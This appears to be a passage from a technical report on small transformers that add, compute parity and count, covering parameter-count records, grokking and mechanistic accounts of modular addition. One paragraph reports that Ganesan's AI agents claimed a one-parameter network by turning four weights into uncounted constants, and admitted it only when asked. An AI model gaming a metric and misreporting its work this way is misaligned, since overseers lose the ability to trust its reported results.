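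Success depended heavily on the training examples. In a typical run, the network got almost no complete sums right for 20,000 steps or more, then its accuracy jumped to over 90% within a few thousand steps, a pattern called grokking. In Zarechnev's older recipe, 30% of the training examples were carry-heavy sums, which were withdrawn once the network got more than 90% of tokens right. Accuracy then fell, the carry-heavy sums came back, and the cycle repeated. His newer recipe starts with 80% carry-heavy sums and lowers that share on a fixed schedule. For the smaller networks, the share reaches zero between steps 15,000 and 45,000.

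About one random seed in ten succeeded with the older recipe at 75 parameters, and three out of three succeeded with the newer one at 74. Zarechnev describes this as an improvement from about 10% to 100% of seeds, but three runs are too few to establish that. If only half of all seeds worked, three runs would still all succeed one time in eight. The newer recipe changed both the share and the schedule, so it isn't clear how much each contributed. For the 57-parameter network he names one working seed, 777, and gives no success rate, so the result shows that training can reach such weights but not how reliably.

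### How large is the gap?

Zarechnev uses these numbers to measure a "discoverability gap", the extra parameters needed when the solution isn't known in advance. Based on three hand-coded networks, he takes 36 to 40 parameters as the minimum the task requires, and he concludes that training needs 1.43 times as many. That ratio uses the upper end of his range, and later hand-set networks change it a great deal.

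| Hand-set network used for comparison | Parameters | 57 divided by that number |
|---|---|---|
| Upper end of Zarechnev's range | 40 | 1.43 |
| Litzenberger | 36 | 1.58 |
| Best on AdderBoard, April 2026 | 10 | 5.7 |
| Ganesan, October 2026 | 5 | 11.4 |

The figure of 1.43 is out of date, and 11.4 isn't a reliable measure of the gap either, because the count depends on what people agree to call a parameter. Litzenberger's network has 95 parameters if every nonzero entry counts and 36 if direct copies are excluded. He says more generous conventions could bring the count down to about 12. His published code, *TinyAdder*, also includes a version with 9 parameters, which he admits is "pushing the rules". Ganesan gives the previous record as 10 under strict counting, or 6 if one accepts a disputed entry.

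Ganesan's agents exploited this ambiguity. In the session after the 5-parameter result, they reported a network with one parameter. They had turned the other four weights into constants in the program code, which the parameter counter didn't include. They disclosed this when Ganesan asked about risks for a reviewer. A stricter counter that included such constants again gave a total of 5.

Similar choices affect the trained network's parameter count. Zarechnev leaves out four numbers that define the fixed spiral of positions and six position values fixed at zero. Paradigm's *About the Addition Competition* describes a similar contest that also counts frozen parameters and most stored constants. Under its rules, these ten numbers could count, depending on how the code stores them.

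The parameter count leaves out most of what the designers know. The 5-parameter network uses a positional encoding with period 11 and a cosine output, and these choices build much of the addition into the architecture. Trained networks benefit from this kind of knowledge too. Zarechnev took the idea of rotating queries relative to keys from a hand-coded 40-parameter network, which let him remove 11 parameters from his trained network.

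The two records also come from different architectures. Litzenberger's network has two layers, a modified softmax and 64-bit arithmetic, while Zarechnev's has one layer and a different kind of feed-forward unit. A better test of whether training can find working weights would fix one architecture, confirm that some set of weights makes it add correctly, and then train it from many random starting points. The records are only the smallest networks found so far in each category, and neither is a proven minimum.

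### How larger trained models add

Trained networks that haven't been made as small as possible also don't seem to add in one uniform way. *Understanding Addition in Transformers* (Quirke and Barez, 2024) analyses a one-layer transformer trained on addition, which computes the digits of the answer in parallel streams and uses different algorithms for digits in different positions. The paper also identifies and explains a rare kind of sum with high loss, where a carry has to pass through several columns that each add up to 9. Because such sums are rare among randomly drawn training examples, mistakes on them add very little to the average loss.

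Large language models learn addition as a by-product of predicting text. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three of them on sums of numbers below 100. They found that the models represent a number as a point on a helix, which combines its size with its position on several circles. One circle repeats every ten numbers, so it encodes the last digit. Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models add by combining the angles of the two numbers, a method already found in small networks trained on modular addition. Ganesan's network uses the same geometry when it reads out a digit with a cosine, but its circle was designed rather than learned.

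Nikankin and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, give a less orderly account based on individual neurons. Each important neuron responds to a simple pattern, such as one of the numbers falling within a certain range, and raises the scores of answers that fit. No single neuron determines the sum, but many together usually favour the correct one. The two accounts may be compatible, since a model could store numbers on circles and still use many separate neurons to combine them. Neither involves the column-by-column procedure taught at school.

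## Parity and counting: solutions that exist and that training misses

Parity is the question of whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. The string 10110 has three, so the answer is yes. A machine with two states can answer for strings of any length by switching state at every 1. Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, note that recurrent networks learn parity easily and get longer strings right too. Transformers struggle to learn it, although researchers have found weights by hand that let a two-layer transformer answer correctly at every length.

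A transformer can fail in three ways. Training may not lower the error on the training strings. The network may fit those strings but get new strings of the same length wrong. Or it may get both right but fail on longer strings. An explanation for one of these failures may not explain the others.

### How little one bit can change

In 2020 Michael Hahn proved a limit on how much one input bit can change the output of attention. If the attention scores in a head lie between $-b$ and $b$, no position in a string of $n$ tokens can receive more than $e^{2b}/n$ of the attention. Flipping one bit changes the vector at one position, so the head's output at any other position changes by at most a constant divided by $n$. If later layers can amplify a change only by a bounded factor, the network's final score also changes by at most a constant divided by $n$.

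In parity, flipping any bit changes the answer, so the scores for "odd" and "even" can differ by at most a constant divided by $n$. Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, explain that the network may still put every string on the correct side of 1/2, but its probabilities approach 1/2 as strings get longer. The cross-entropy then approaches one bit per string, the same as random guessing.

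Hahn also showed that a transformer cannot represent parity at all lengths if each head attends to exactly one position.

### A transformer that computes parity

Chiang and Cholak showed that a softmax transformer can compute parity correctly at every length by constructing one. They started from a 1986 design by Rumelhart and colleagues, a feed-forward network that computes parity for a fixed number of bits. Its first layer compares the number of ones, $k$, with every threshold from 1 up to the length of the string, and outputs 1 for each threshold that $k$ reaches. The second layer adds the outputs for odd thresholds and subtracts the outputs for even thresholds. If the string has three ones, the result is $1-1+1=1$, which means odd.

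A feed-forward network of this type needs more units for longer strings. The transformer uses its positions in place of those extra units. It has two layers with two heads each and a nine-dimensional residual stream. An extra token at position 0 supplies the answer, and $n$ is the number of tokens, including this one. The positional encoding of position $i$ contains $i/n$ and either $+1$ if $i$ is even or $-1$ if $i$ is odd.

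In the first layer, an averaging head gives every position the values $k/n$ and $1/n$. The feed-forward layer then computes

$$\frac{1}{n}\Big[\mathrm{ReLU}(k-i-1)-2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(k-i)+\mathrm{ReLU}(k-i+1)\Big],$$

which is the equality test from earlier in the report, without the final division by the tolerance. The result is $1/n$ at position $k$ and 0 everywhere else, so the network has marked the position whose number equals the count of ones.

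In the second layer, the network finds out whether the marked position is odd. One head gives odd positions more weight, the other gives even positions more weight, and the network subtracts the second result from the first. When $n$ is even, the final score is

$$s=(-1)^{k+1}\,\frac{2\tanh c}{n^2},$$

where $c$ is a positive constant that sets how strongly the heads prefer one kind of position. The score is positive if $k$ is odd and negative if $k$ is even. When $n$ is odd, the formula is longer but the sign is the same.

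For 10110, $n$ is 6 and $k$ is 3, so the network marks position 3 with 1/6. If $c=1$, the first head gives that position 0.294 of its attention and the second gives it 0.040. The score is $(0.294-0.040)/6=0.042$, and the probability of "odd" is 0.511. With 999 bits, an odd string gets a probability of about 0.5000004. Chiang and Cholak ran the network on strings of up to 1,000 symbols without errors. With longer strings, its probabilities approached 1/2, as Hahn's result requires.

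### What layer normalization changes

Layer normalization can make the network's predictions confident by amplifying a tiny signal. Chiang and Cholak store every value together with its negative, and they add a layer that clears the residual stream except for $s$ and $-s$. However small $s$ was, normalization turns these into $\pm\sqrt{d/2}$, where $d$ is the width of the stream. A large enough output weight then brings the cross-entropy arbitrarily close to zero at every input length.

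This works only if the small constant $\epsilon$ under the square root is zero. The positive constant that implementations use caps the amplification, so Hahn's limit applies again. In Chiang and Cholak's tests, the cross-entropy did not depend on length with $\epsilon=0$. With a positive constant, it was lower than without normalization, but it still rose with length.

Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026) prove a stronger version of the limit in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*. They require the network's score to clear a fixed margin on either side of zero. If $\epsilon$ is positive and the weights stay within fixed bounds, no single network can do this at all lengths for any function that depends on its input, even one as simple as "is the first bit a 1?".

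The positional encoding $i/n$ also depends on the length of the string. *A completely uniform transformer for parity* (2025) presents a three-layer network whose weights and positional encodings are the same at every length. If the string contains at least one 1, the network computes a number $\theta$ that is positive for an even number of ones and negative for an odd number. To cover the string of all zeros, it also computes $1/(2n)-k/n$, where $n$ is the number of bits and $k$ the number of ones, which is positive only when $k=0$. The larger of the two numbers always has the correct sign.

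### Training runs on parity

Chiang and Cholak also trained transformers on parity. These had the same positional encodings and the same number of layers and heads as their construction, with a 16-dimensional residual stream. They did not learn the task, and neither did networks trained with many other settings.

To show why training would have trouble finding their solution, they varied the single weight that computes $k/n$. Its correct value is 1. At 1.002, the network treats a string with 500 ones as if it had 501, marks the wrong position and gives the wrong answer. At 1.004, the count comes out as 502 and the answer is right again. The loss therefore swings up and down rapidly as this weight changes, and its slope at a given point gives little information about where the correct value is.

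Others trained different transformers and got different results:

| Training runs | Bits per string in training | Result at those lengths | Longer strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chiang and Cholak, 2 layers | varied | not learned | – |
| Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, 4 layers | 8 | 50–59% on the training data | – |
| Hahn and Rofin, successful runs only | one length per network, from 4 to 30 | learned | – |
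| Shaw and colleagues, 8 to 40 layers | up to 20 | 100% | about 50% if there are more than 20 ones |

The most surprising result is from Altabaa and colleagues. A lookup table with 256 entries, one for each string of 8 bits, would have solved the task. Their network, which had a 256-dimensional residual stream, reached between 49.7% and 59.1% accuracy on the training data in five runs from different random starting points. Lack of data can't explain this, because the training set had 65,536 examples.

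Hahn and Rofin's networks learned parity for much longer strings. At 30 bits there are about a billion possible strings, too many to memorize. However, they wanted to study networks that compute parity, so they discarded every run whose error stayed above a threshold. Their results show that training can succeed at these lengths, but not how often. The two experiments also differ in several ways, so comparing them doesn't reveal which difference matters. Hahn and Rofin used networks in which every position attends to the whole string, with learned positional encodings. Altabaa and colleagues used networks in which each position attends only to itself and earlier positions, with rotary encodings, which rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on position.

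The networks that Shaw and colleagues trained for comparison with ALTA failed only on longer strings. Chiang and Cholak found the same type of failure on a much easier task, FIRST, in which the network reports whether the first bit is a 1. Transformers trained on short strings fitted them well, but those trained on strings of length 10 did hardly better than guessing on strings of length 1,000. Each additional token takes some attention away from the first position, and fitting short strings does not require attention scores large enough to prevent this.

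Chiang and Cholak corrected this by multiplying the attention scores by $\ln n$. A head's scores have to grow at this rate to keep its attention on one position, as the bound on softmax leakage earlier in the report shows. With the change, the networks classified all the long test strings correctly. In English-to-Vietnamese translation with short training sentences and long test sentences, the change also raised the BLEU score, a standard measure of translation quality, from 11.4 to 12.4.

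Chang and Bisk (2024), in *Language Models Need Inductive Biases to Count Inductively*, separate difficulty in fitting data from difficulty with longer inputs. They name three barriers to handling longer inputs: the network meets positions it has never seen, must produce counts larger than any in training, and must connect tokens that are further apart. Shifting the positional encodings during training removed only the first barrier.

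### Counting with more letters than dimensions

Parity needs only the last bit of a count. In the Query Count task from *When Can Transformers Count to n?* (Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024), a transformer has to report how many times the final token of a sequence occurs. The letter-counting network by Behrens and colleagues, written out earlier, solves almost the same task by averaging one-hot embeddings. This works at any context length if the width $d$ is at least the vocabulary size $m$.

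With fewer dimensions than tokens, some embeddings have to overlap. For example, four letters can be embedded in two dimensions with a as $(1,0)$, b as $(0,1)$, c as $(-1,0)$ and d as $(0,-1)$. The strings bdaa and caaa both add up to $(2,0)$ and both end in a, but the first contains two a's and the second three. After an averaging head, no feed-forward layer can tell the strings apart. Less symmetric embeddings would avoid exact collisions, but different counts would then lie very close together. Yehudai and colleagues prove that once $m$ is at least $2d$, this way of counting makes errors of order $\sqrt n$ on some inputs, whatever the embeddings.

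Alternatively, the query can attend mainly to tokens identical to itself, and the network can read the count from the attention weights. This works with as few as about $\log m$ dimensions. But attention weights shrink as the count rises, so the feed-forward layer has to invert a function like $1/x$. For a context of 1,000 tokens, it has to distinguish 1/999 from 1/1000, which differ by about a millionth. Yehudai and colleagues prove that a ReLU layer needs a number of units proportional to $n$ to do this well enough. A network of fixed size therefore can't use this method to count in arbitrarily long contexts.

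Finding how often the most frequent token occurs is harder. Suppose the first half of a sequence lists one set and the second half lists another. The highest count is 2 if the sets share a member and 1 if they don't, so a single attention layer has to carry enough information about the first half to compare it with the second. Yehudai and colleagues use this to prove that $d$ times the number of heads times the bits of precision must be at least proportional to the smaller of $m$ and $n$. The proof covers only one layer, since deeper networks can spread the comparison over many positions.

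Experiments tested whether training runs into the same threshold by varying the width, vocabulary and context length of small transformers trained from scratch. Accuracy dropped once the vocabulary was larger than the width. Networks trained on small vocabularies or short contexts also failed on larger vocabularies or longer contexts. Pretrained models from Google's Gemini and Gemma families counted well when a text used only two symbols, but much worse with larger vocabularies.

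The drop in small networks fits the theory. For large language models the theory is less informative. For any number of layers $L$, Yehudai and colleagues give a lower bound on the counting error for some sequence of $N+1$ tokens:

$$\text{error}\ \ge\ \frac N2-\frac{(HK_1K_2)^L\,R}{m^{1/d}-1}$$

$H$ is the number of heads per layer, $K_1$ and $K_2$ limit how much the value matrices and feed-forward layers can amplify a change, and $R$ limits the length of the embeddings. (As the vocabulary grows, $m^{1/d}$ moves away from 1, as the conclusion requires, although the text accompanying the theorem says it approaches 1.) With 65,536 tokens and 16 dimensions, $m^{1/d}$ is 2, so counting in a context of 10,000 tokens requires $(HK_1K_2)^LR$ to be about 5,000. With 1,024 dimensions, the required value falls to about 54, which two layers that each amplify by a factor of 8 already exceed. The bound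 therefore can't explain why models with thousands of dimensions miscount.

### How much a gradient reveals

In 2017, Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Ohad Shamir and Shaked Shammah gave one explanation for why parity is hard to learn, based on the gradient, the slopes that training follows. Their explanation is for a variant of the task in which only $k$ of the $n$ bits matter and training has to discover which ones.

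Write each bit as $+1$ or $-1$, with $-1$ standing for a one. The parity of the bits in a set $S$ is then their product, $\chi_S(x)=\prod_{i\in S}x_i$, which is $-1$ if the number of ones is odd. Let $F(x)$ be the network's output, and let the loss be half the average squared difference between $F(x)$ and $\chi_S(x)$ over all strings. For a single weight $w$, write $g(x)=\partial F(x)/\partial w$. The slope of the loss is

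$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}=\mathbb{E}[F(x)\,g(x)]-\mathbb{E}[\chi_S(x)\,g(x)].$$

The first term is the same whichever bits matter, so all information about $S$ is in the second, which measures how well $g$ correlates with the parity of the right bits. But parities of different sets are uncorrelated with each other, and for any function $g$ the squared correlations with all of them add up to $\mathbb{E}[g^2]$. There are $\binom nk$ sets of size $k$, so the average squared correlation over these sets is at most

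$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[g^2]}{\binom nk}.$$

With 30 bits of which 3 matter, there are 4,060 possible sets of relevant bits, and the informative part of the slope is typically at most about 1.6% of the size of $g$. With 10 relevant bits, there are about 30 million sets, and the figure falls to 0.02%. The network estimates its slopes by averaging over a batch of $B$ examples, which gives a random error of order $1/\sqrt B$. The informative part exceeds this error only if $B$ is larger than the number of sets, so each step needs about 4,000 examples in the first case and 30 million in the second.

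The same reasoning limits any learner that sees only averages over the data, called statistical queries, each accurate up to some tolerance $\tau$. A quantity between $-1$ and 1 can have a correlation above $\tau$ with at most $1/\tau^2$ parities, so an answer of zero eliminates at most that many candidates. For 100 bits of which 50 matter, there are about $10^{29}$ candidates, and with a tolerance of 0.01 the learner needs around $10^{25}$ averages. A network with a billion weights gets a billion averages per step, so it would need around $10^{16}$ steps.

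Altabaa and colleagues trained transformers on parities of a few fixed positions, and their results fit this argument. The networks learned the task for short strings, but at each length from 64 bits up, at most one of 25 runs succeeded. If the parity depends on three bits, there are 56 possible sets of positions at length 8 and 41,664 at length 64.

But the argument doesn't apply to ordinary parity. If all $n$ bits matter, there is only one candidate set, so the learner doesn't have to find which bits matter, and the bound allows the full signal. Rumelhart and colleagues showed that ordinary feed-forward networks, which are also trained with gradients, can learn parity for a fixed number of bits. If ordinary parity is hard for a transformer in particular, the reason has to involve the architecture or its random starting weights.

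### Enough data and a hard search

Each example gives an equation modulo 2, in which the bits in the hidden subset add up to the label. About 110 random examples almost always determine which of 100 bits matter, and a computer can quickly solve the equations by elimination. Elimination combines individual examples exactly, which can't be done with only their averages.

Colin Wei, Yining Chen and Tengyu Ma proved in 2021 that transformers don't need much data in principle either. If a Turing machine computes a function within $T$ steps, some transformer approximates that function and can be identified from relatively few examples. The number of examples grows polynomially with the machine's number of states, the size of its alphabet and $\log T$. A parity machine needs only a handful of states, whatever the length of the string, and reads the string once, so the number of examples grows very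 slowly with length.

This theorem assumes that some method finds a network that fits the examples well, but it doesn't show that gradient descent will. It addresses whether a good fit on the training data carries over to new strings. The 8-bit networks of Altabaa and colleagues had a different problem, because training never found a good fit.

### Sensitive functions and fragile weights

Hahn and Rofin explain the difficulty of parity by its high average sensitivity. The sensitivity of a function $f$ at a string $x$ is the number of bits in $x$ that would change the answer if flipped. The average sensitivity $as_n(f)$ is the mean of this number over all strings of length $n$. Flipping any bit changes the parity, so parity's average sensitivity is $n$.

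For majority, which asks whether more than half of the bits are ones, flipping a bit can change the answer only if the numbers of ones and zeros are nearly equal. Of the 32 strings of five bits, 20 have two or three ones, and each of these has three bits whose flip changes the answer. The other 12 have none, so the average sensitivity is $20\cdot3/32=1.875$. For long strings of $n$ bits, it approaches $\sqrt{2n/\pi}$. At about 1,000 bits that is about 25, compared with 1,000 for parity. The function that checks whether the first bit is 1 has an average sensitivity of 1 at every length.

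Attention dilutes the influence of a single bit, as Hahn's limit shows, so a sensitive network has to amplify small differences. It can use large weights or let layer normalization divide by a very small standard deviation. Hahn and Rofin prove that

$$C\cdot\mathbb{E}\big[\text{Blowup}(x)^2\big]\ \ge\ \frac{as_n(f)}{\sqrt{n\log n}}-\frac Hn,$$

where $C$ depends on the size of the weights, $H$ is the number of heads, and the blowup measures how much the normalization steps amplify in total. For parity the right-hand side grows roughly like $\sqrt n$, so a network with fixed weights needs more and more amplification as strings get longer. For majority it doesn't grow.

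The amplification is fragile because it depends on a vector's entries being almost equal, and a random change to the weights will usually push them apart. Hahn and Rofin prove that for a transformer with outputs $\pm1$ and a width more than 12 times its depth, even a tiny random change to the weights changes the output on long strings by an average squared amount of at least about $as_n/n$. For parity this is close to 1, the loss of a network that always outputs 0. Networks that compute parity at every length are therefore surrounded by much less sensitive networks. Chiang and Cholak had seen this fragility with one weight of one construction, and the theorem shows that no construction for the standard architecture can avoid it.

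Hahn and Rofin tested this on trained networks by measuring fragility, which is how much the output moves when small random changes are added to the weights. For parity, fragility grew steadily between 4 and 30 bits. For three other tasks (computing the majority, the first bit and the average of the bits), it was orders of magnitude smaller and hardly grew. In 39 successful parity runs at 25 bits, the network became much more fragile when the loss suddenly dropped. When a network outputs the running parity after each bit, every step has low sensitivity, and fragility stayed low even at around 300 bits.

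They also tested transformers on new strings of the same length, using random functions of 10 bits. They trained the networks on 128, 256 or 512 of the 1,024 strings and had them label the rest. The resulting functions were less sensitive than the true ones, and the fewer examples the networks had seen, the less sensitive the functions were. The training data for a random function don't determine the other labels, so this experiment shows how transformers generalize when the data leave the answer open. They favor functions whose output rarely changes when one bit is flipped, whereas parity changes with every flip.

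### What the theory covers at short lengths

Kövér and colleagues look at how sensitivity is distributed, and count the strings on which no single flip changes the answer. Parity has no such strings, and majority has exponentially many. They prove that if the weights are random, the network has at least

$$N^{\frac{D-1}{2L}-5}$$

such strings at every sufficiently large length $N$, with probability 1, where $D$ is the width and $L$ the number of layers. The proof allows $\epsilon=0$. Weights that compute parity at all lengths with a fixed margin therefore take up no volume at all, and a random draw will miss them. In their experiments, randomly initialized transformers were strongly skewed toward low sensitivity under four initialization schemes. Training didn't remove the bias, and networks trained on parity did not reach the correct distribution.

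Kövér and colleagues call such functions "provably unlearnable", which is stronger than what they prove. Their theorem concerns weights drawn at random, but training starts from a random point and follows the gradient. The theorem also covers the first-bit task, which their own transformers learned reliably at moderate lengths. They acknowledge this and point out that the result applies only to sufficiently long inputs. At any single length, a network that exceeds its required margin usually still works after a small enough change to its weights, so the good weights occupy a nonzero volume.

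By a rough calculation, "sufficiently long" means at least about 207 bits for a network with 256 dimensions and 4 layers. The exponent is then about 27, and at shorter lengths the guaranteed number $N^{27}$ exceeds the number of possible strings. At 100 bits, for example, $N^{27}$ is about $10^{54}$, but only about $10^{30}$ strings exist. The theorem therefore can't apply to a network of this size at 8 bits, where the similar network of Altabaa and colleagues failed to fit its training data. Hahn and Rofin's theorem also concerns the limit of long inputs, and they say that it describes the loss around a solution but doesn't track how training moves.

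The gradient argument doesn't explain the failure at 8 bits either. Even if training had to find out which of the 8 bits matter, there would be only 256 possible sets, and the informative part of the slope would typically be about a sixteenth of the size of $g$, which a few thousand examples can reveal. This is an average over all sets, though, and the informative part may be smaller for the full set than for most. Parity of all $n$ bits is the most sensitive of these functions, and if $g$ has low average sensitivity, its squared correlation with that parity is at most the average sensitivity divided by $n$, which is a weak limit at 8 bits. Altabaa and colleagues suspect that the sensitivity theory comes closest to the right mechanism, because their networks failed in training even though transformers can represent parity. Their experiment shows that the failure lies in the search for weights,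 but it doesn't test whether sharp, isolated solutions cause it.

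## Tasks where training finds a different algorithm

Altabaa and colleagues tested seven theories of what transformers can do against the behaviour of trained networks. Predictions that a task is hard held up much better than predictions that it is easy. One reason they give is that many "easy" predictions rest on handcrafted constructions, which training may never find. Training sometimes finds no solution to parity. On other tasks it finds a solution, but with a different algorithm from the handcrafted one.

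### Modular addition on a circle

Adding modulo $P$ means keeping only the remainder after dividing the sum by $P$, so $8+6=2$ modulo 12, as on a clock. The obvious way to set the weights by hand is to make the feed-forward layer a lookup table with one hidden unit for each pair of numbers, which takes 12,769 units for $P=113$.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer with 512 hidden units on this task. They used 30% of all pairs for training, about 3,800, and tested on the rest. The network quickly got the training pairs right but did badly on the others until about 10,000 passes through the training data, when its test accuracy rose to nearly 100%.

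The network had learned to add by rotation. Its embedding turns each number $a$ into $\cos(wa)$ and $\sin(wa)$, a point on a circle, where $w=2\pi k/P$ and $k$ is a whole number called the frequency. The attention heads and the feed-forward layer then compute the position of the sum:

$$\cos(w(a+b))=\cos(wa)\cos(wb)-\sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

$$\sin(w(a+b))=\sin(wa)\cos(wb)+\cos(wa)\sin(wb)$$

The output matrix gives each possible answer $c$ the score $\cos(w(a+b-c))$, which is a weighted sum of these two values. The right answer gets the highest score, as in Ganesan's five-parameter adder.

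Take $5+4$ modulo 7. At frequency 1, neighbouring numbers are 51.4 degrees apart, so 5 lies at 257.1 degrees and 4 at 205.7. The angles add up to 462.9, which is a full turn plus 102.9 degrees, the position of 2. The table gives the scores for three frequencies:

| Answer | $k=1$ | $k=2$ | $k=3$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | **3.0** |
| 1 and 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
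| 0 and 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 5 and 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |

2 scores highest at every frequency, but the runner-up differs, so adding the scores widens the gap. This matters more when $P$ is large. With $P=113$ and a single frequency, the highest-scoring wrong answers score 0.998. The trained network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. At frequency 14, the highest-scoring wrong answers are 8 away from the right one, because $14\cdot8=112$ is one step short of a full turn. At frequency 35, the same answers score −0.99.

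Nanda and colleagues also tested this account by intervening in the network. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output scores raised the loss considerably, while removing everything else lowered it by 70%. They then replaced the activations of 433 of the 512 hidden units with simple formulas, each using sines and cosines of a single frequency. The loss rose by 3% and accuracy stayed the same.

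### Leaving the memorized solution

The same network first memorized its training examples and then switched to computing with the circle. Nanda and colleagues tracked the switch by repeatedly removing the five frequencies from the output scores and measuring the loss on the training pairs. For the first 1,400 passes the removal barely raised the loss, so the network was relying on memorization. Between 1,400 and 9,400 passes it raised the loss more and more, so the circle was already forming, although test performance had not yet improved. Test loss fell suddenly only between 9,400 and 14,000 passes, when weight decay removed the memorized part.

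Their explanation is that the rotation algorithm solves the task with smaller weights, which weight decay favors. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) describes the same process as a competition between two families of circuits, one that memorizes and one that generalizes, and hypothesizes that only these two families matter for the loss. The networks that Nanda and colleagues trained generalized only with weight decay or some other regularization. With enough training data, the delay before generalization disappeared, and training and test loss fell together.

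Regularization isn't always necessary, however. In *Grokking modular arithmetic*, Gromov (2023) trained a simpler network with no attention and one hidden layer whose units square their input, using squared error as the loss. It generalized with plain gradient descent and no regularization, provided that the training set covered a large enough share of the pairs. Weight decay only made it generalize sooner and with less data.

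For this network Gromov also worked out the weights by hand. With $w_k=2\pi k/P$, hidden unit $k$ computes

$$\big(\cos(w_ka+\varphi_k)+\cos(w_kb+\psi_k)\big)^2,$$

where $\varphi_k$ and $\psi_k$ are random shifts. Multiplying out the square produces the useful term $\cos(w_k(a+b)+\varphi_k+\psi_k)$, plus a constant and waves in $2a$, $2b$ and $a-b$. The output weight from unit $k$ to answer $c$ is $\cos(w_kc+\varphi_k+\psi_k)$. When the network multiplies this by the useful term, the shifts cancel in one part of the product and leave $\tfrac12\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$. These parts add up over all units when $c$ is the right answer. Everything else still contains random shifts and mostly cancels out. With more hidden units the cancellation improves.

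Training found weights of nearly the same form as the hand-set ones, with shifts approximately related in the way the construction requires. The trained shifts were not random, though, and they cancelled the unwanted terms better than the designed shifts did.

### Clock and pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found that a small change to the transformer can lead to a different method of adding. For $P=59$, they compared two one-layer transformers, one with ordinary attention and one in which every position received the same fixed attention weight, so the second could only add the embeddings of the two numbers before the feed-forward layer.

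They call the rotation method the clock. Its formulas multiply a value from one number by a value from the other, and attention can do this because it multiplies values by weights that themselves depend on the input. Without adjustable attention, the network used a method they call the pizza. It averages the two points on the circle, which gives a point inside it:

$$\cos\!\big(\tfrac{w(a-b)}2\big)\cdot\Big(\cos\tfrac{w(a+b)}2,\ \sin\tfrac{w(a+b)}2\Big)$$

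On a clock face, 8 is at 240 degrees and 6 is at 180. Their midpoint is at 210 degrees, and doubling that gives 420, which is the same as 60 degrees, or 2 o'clock. For 10 and 3, the midpoint is at 15 degrees, and doubling gives 30, or 1 o'clock. The average of those two angles is 195 degrees, on the opposite side of the clock from the midpoint. This sometimes happens, but it doesn't change the result, because doubling turns the half-turn difference into a full turn.

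The feed-forward layer can double the angle $t$ approximately with absolute values, since $|\cos t|-|\sin t|\approx\cos 2t$. Each absolute value takes two ReLU units, because $|x|=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. The trained network used a more complicated combination of this kind. The resulting score for answer $c$ is

$$\big|\cos\!\big(\tfrac{w(a-b)}2\big)\big|\cos(w(a+b-c)),$$

whereas the clock's score has only the second factor.

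The extra factor is a weakness when the two numbers are opposite each other on the circle. On a clock face, 1 and 7, 2 and 8, and 3 and 9 all have the centre as their midpoint, so the midpoint can't distinguish their sums. With an odd modulus, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but nearly opposite pairs cause the same problem. The pizza network therefore needs several circles, so that pairs opposite on one circle are closer on another. It got 32.8% of all sums right with only its main circle and 91.4% with three circles. The clock network got 100% with three.

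Zhong and colleagues then varied the attention gradually between the fixed and the ordinary kind. Networks near the fixed end mostly learned the pizza algorithm, and those near the ordinary end mostly learned the clock, with a fairly sharp boundary between them. In wider networks, the attention had to be closer to ordinary before the clock appeared. Zhong and colleagues think extra width strengthens the feed-forward part more than it strengthens attention.

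Most of their networks fitted neither description, at least by a strict test of whether the embeddings form circles. Among one-layer transformers, 34% passed the test, compared with 10%, 12% and 6% of those with two, three and four layers. Some of the others had embeddings arranged along a line or a three-dimensional curve, and nobody knew how those networks added.

### One algorithm or several?

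McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues later disputed that these are different algorithms. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), they argue that clocks, pizzas and networks without attention all follow one template, an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. You can use that theorem to recover a number from its remainders. For example, if a sum modulo 91 leaves remainder 3 after division by 7 and remainder 10 after division by 13, it must be 10.

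A prime modulus such as 113 has no factors to divide by, but a hidden unit can do something similar. At frequency 14, numbers that are 8 apart are neighbours on the circle, so a unit may be active when the answer is near 20, 28 or 36 and inactive for most others. Units with other frequencies pick out other sets, and the right answer is the only one on which they all agree. McCracken and colleagues also prove how many frequencies are enough. If a network modulo $n$ uses $m$ frequencies drawn at random, the right answer outscores every other by more than $\delta m$ with probability at least $\rho$, provided that

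$$m>\frac{2\ln n-2\ln(2-2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta)-1}.$$

For $n=113$, $\delta=0.1$ and $\rho=\tfrac12$ this gives 3.9, so four frequencies have at least an even chance of producing a gap above 0.4. A modulus ten times as large needs about two more frequencies. In trained networks, the number of frequencies also grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus.

Gromov's network used every available frequency, while the network of Nanda and colleagues used five. McCracken and colleagues found that adding either a trainable embedding table or a second hidden layer makes training settle on a few frequencies, which may help explain the difference. They don't know why these additions have that effect.

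The template covers many implementations, so it doesn't settle whether a given network uses the clock algorithm, which multiplies, or the pizza algorithm, which averages. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) conclude that the clock "does not occur naturally in practice". They examined the inputs to the first hidden layer, where a typical unit receives $\cos(wa+\varphi)+\cos(wb+\varphi)$. The shift is the same for both numbers, so this input depends only on the sum of the two points on the circle. They also examined a clock network and a pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published. In both, the inputs to a group of units with the same frequency formed a disc, as expected for the pizza algorithm.

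That is strong evidence against the view that attention has already added the angles. But Zhong and colleagues had mainly measured the two networks' outputs, which do differ. The score of the right answer depended strongly on the difference between the two numbers in the pizza network, and much less in the clock network. Both findings may be correct, if the networks form the same disc but later steps treat it differently.

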